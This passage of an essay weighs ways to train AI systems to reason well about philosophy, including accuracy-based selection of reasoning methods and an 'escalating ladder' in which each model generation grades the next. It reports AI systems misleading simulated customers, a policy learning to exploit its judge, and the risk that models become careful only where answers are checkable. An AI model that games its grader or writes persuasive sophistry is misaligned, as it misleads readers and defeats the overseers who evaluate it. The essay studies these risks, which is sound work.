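The penalty can't apply to most philosophical questions, because nobody knows the answers. It would help with them only if the restraint it teaches in other subjects carried over. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince a judge generalized more easily to new problems than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the next. This gives some reason to hope that restraint would generalize too.

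On the other hand, a capable policy can easily tell a chemistry question from a question about the dead. It might learn to be careful only when someone could check its answer, especially if the same training rewarded philosophy essays for winning approval. The two kinds of question also lead to different mistakes. A penalty for invented statistics may do little about equivocation, so the checkable questions would need to include some that people often get wrong because of bad reasoning.

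### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Bentham's Bulldog describes another way to use questions with known answers, and attributes the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One system might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general theories. They would test the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the most accurate approach on philosophical questions.

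This plan selects for accuracy, and no grader has to find the philosophy convincing. It also relies on the reasonable idea that someone whose methods work well wherever we can check them deserves some trust where we can't.

The tests may not distinguish between approaches that lead to different philosophical conclusions. If a surgeon kills one patient to save five, one system might treat our horror as evidence that the killing is wrong, while another treats it as a bias. Both could be equally good at predicting elections and proving theorems, because neither task depends on how much weight moral intuitions deserve. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right methods may differ between subjects, and that reaching the correct moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

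Existing benchmarks suggest a similar limit. According to Cooper and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the multiple-choice questions on decision theory correctly, while the best scores for judging philosophical arguments were well below the estimated ceiling. Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model on many other benchmarks, but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. These results compare models rather than ways of reasoning, so they are only loosely relevant to Shulman's plan.

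An accurate system could still write sophistry. The assistants in the simulated shop seemed to keep track of the facts while misleading their customers. If developers also trained the chosen system to write essays that people liked, readers couldn't tell from its good record in mathematics whether an essay gave the system's real reasons or just persuasive ones.

### Each generation grading the next

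Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reached conclusions the philosophers liked. Training on those grades would produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers. Each generation of systems would then grade the next.

The plan depends on the premise that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. This is clearly true in some cases, such as good counterexamples. Very few philosophers had thought of Gettier cases before Edmund Gettier's three-page paper in 1963, but most who read it could see the problem.

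Recognizing a bad argument can be much harder. Philosophers have spent centuries trying to say exactly what is wrong with Anselm's ontological argument. A grader sometimes has to do original philosophy to find the flaw in a new argument, and if it can't find the flaw, it may mistake the argument for a discovery.

The DeepMind experiment gives some support to both sides. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the mathematics problems, yet training on its verdicts alone produced a policy that solved 72.6% at its peak. So a grader can improve a policy beyond the grader's own level, at least in mathematics and with a policy that had more potential to begin with. But after that peak the policy got worse as it learned to exploit the judge, which could no longer reliably recognize good solutions.

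Bentham's Bulldog says that many readers can recognize Derek Parfit's work as excellent. But Parfit hadn't learned those readers' particular blind spots from grades they gave him, as a trained policy would have learned its grader's. Readers might therefore be able to recognize excellent work in ordinary philosophy but not in philosophy that training has fitted to the grader.

Mistakes could also pass from one generation of models to the next. Suppose the human philosophers are slightly too impressed by a certain kind of thought experiment. The first models would learn to use it often, and might reward it when they grade their successors. Each generation would then give the next high grades, even as the arguments got worse. Grading the reasoning separately from the conclusions wouldn't reveal a fault that all the graders shared.

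Small steps between generations might help. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate, so developers could add it to the ladder by having a critic as capable as the new writer help the older judge.

Something like the ladder may happen anyway. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. To audit philosophy essays, people who took no part in the training would read a sample slowly and look for mistakes the judges had missed. They would need far more time per essay than a training run allows, and they could still miss mistakes because of blind spots they shared with the original graders.
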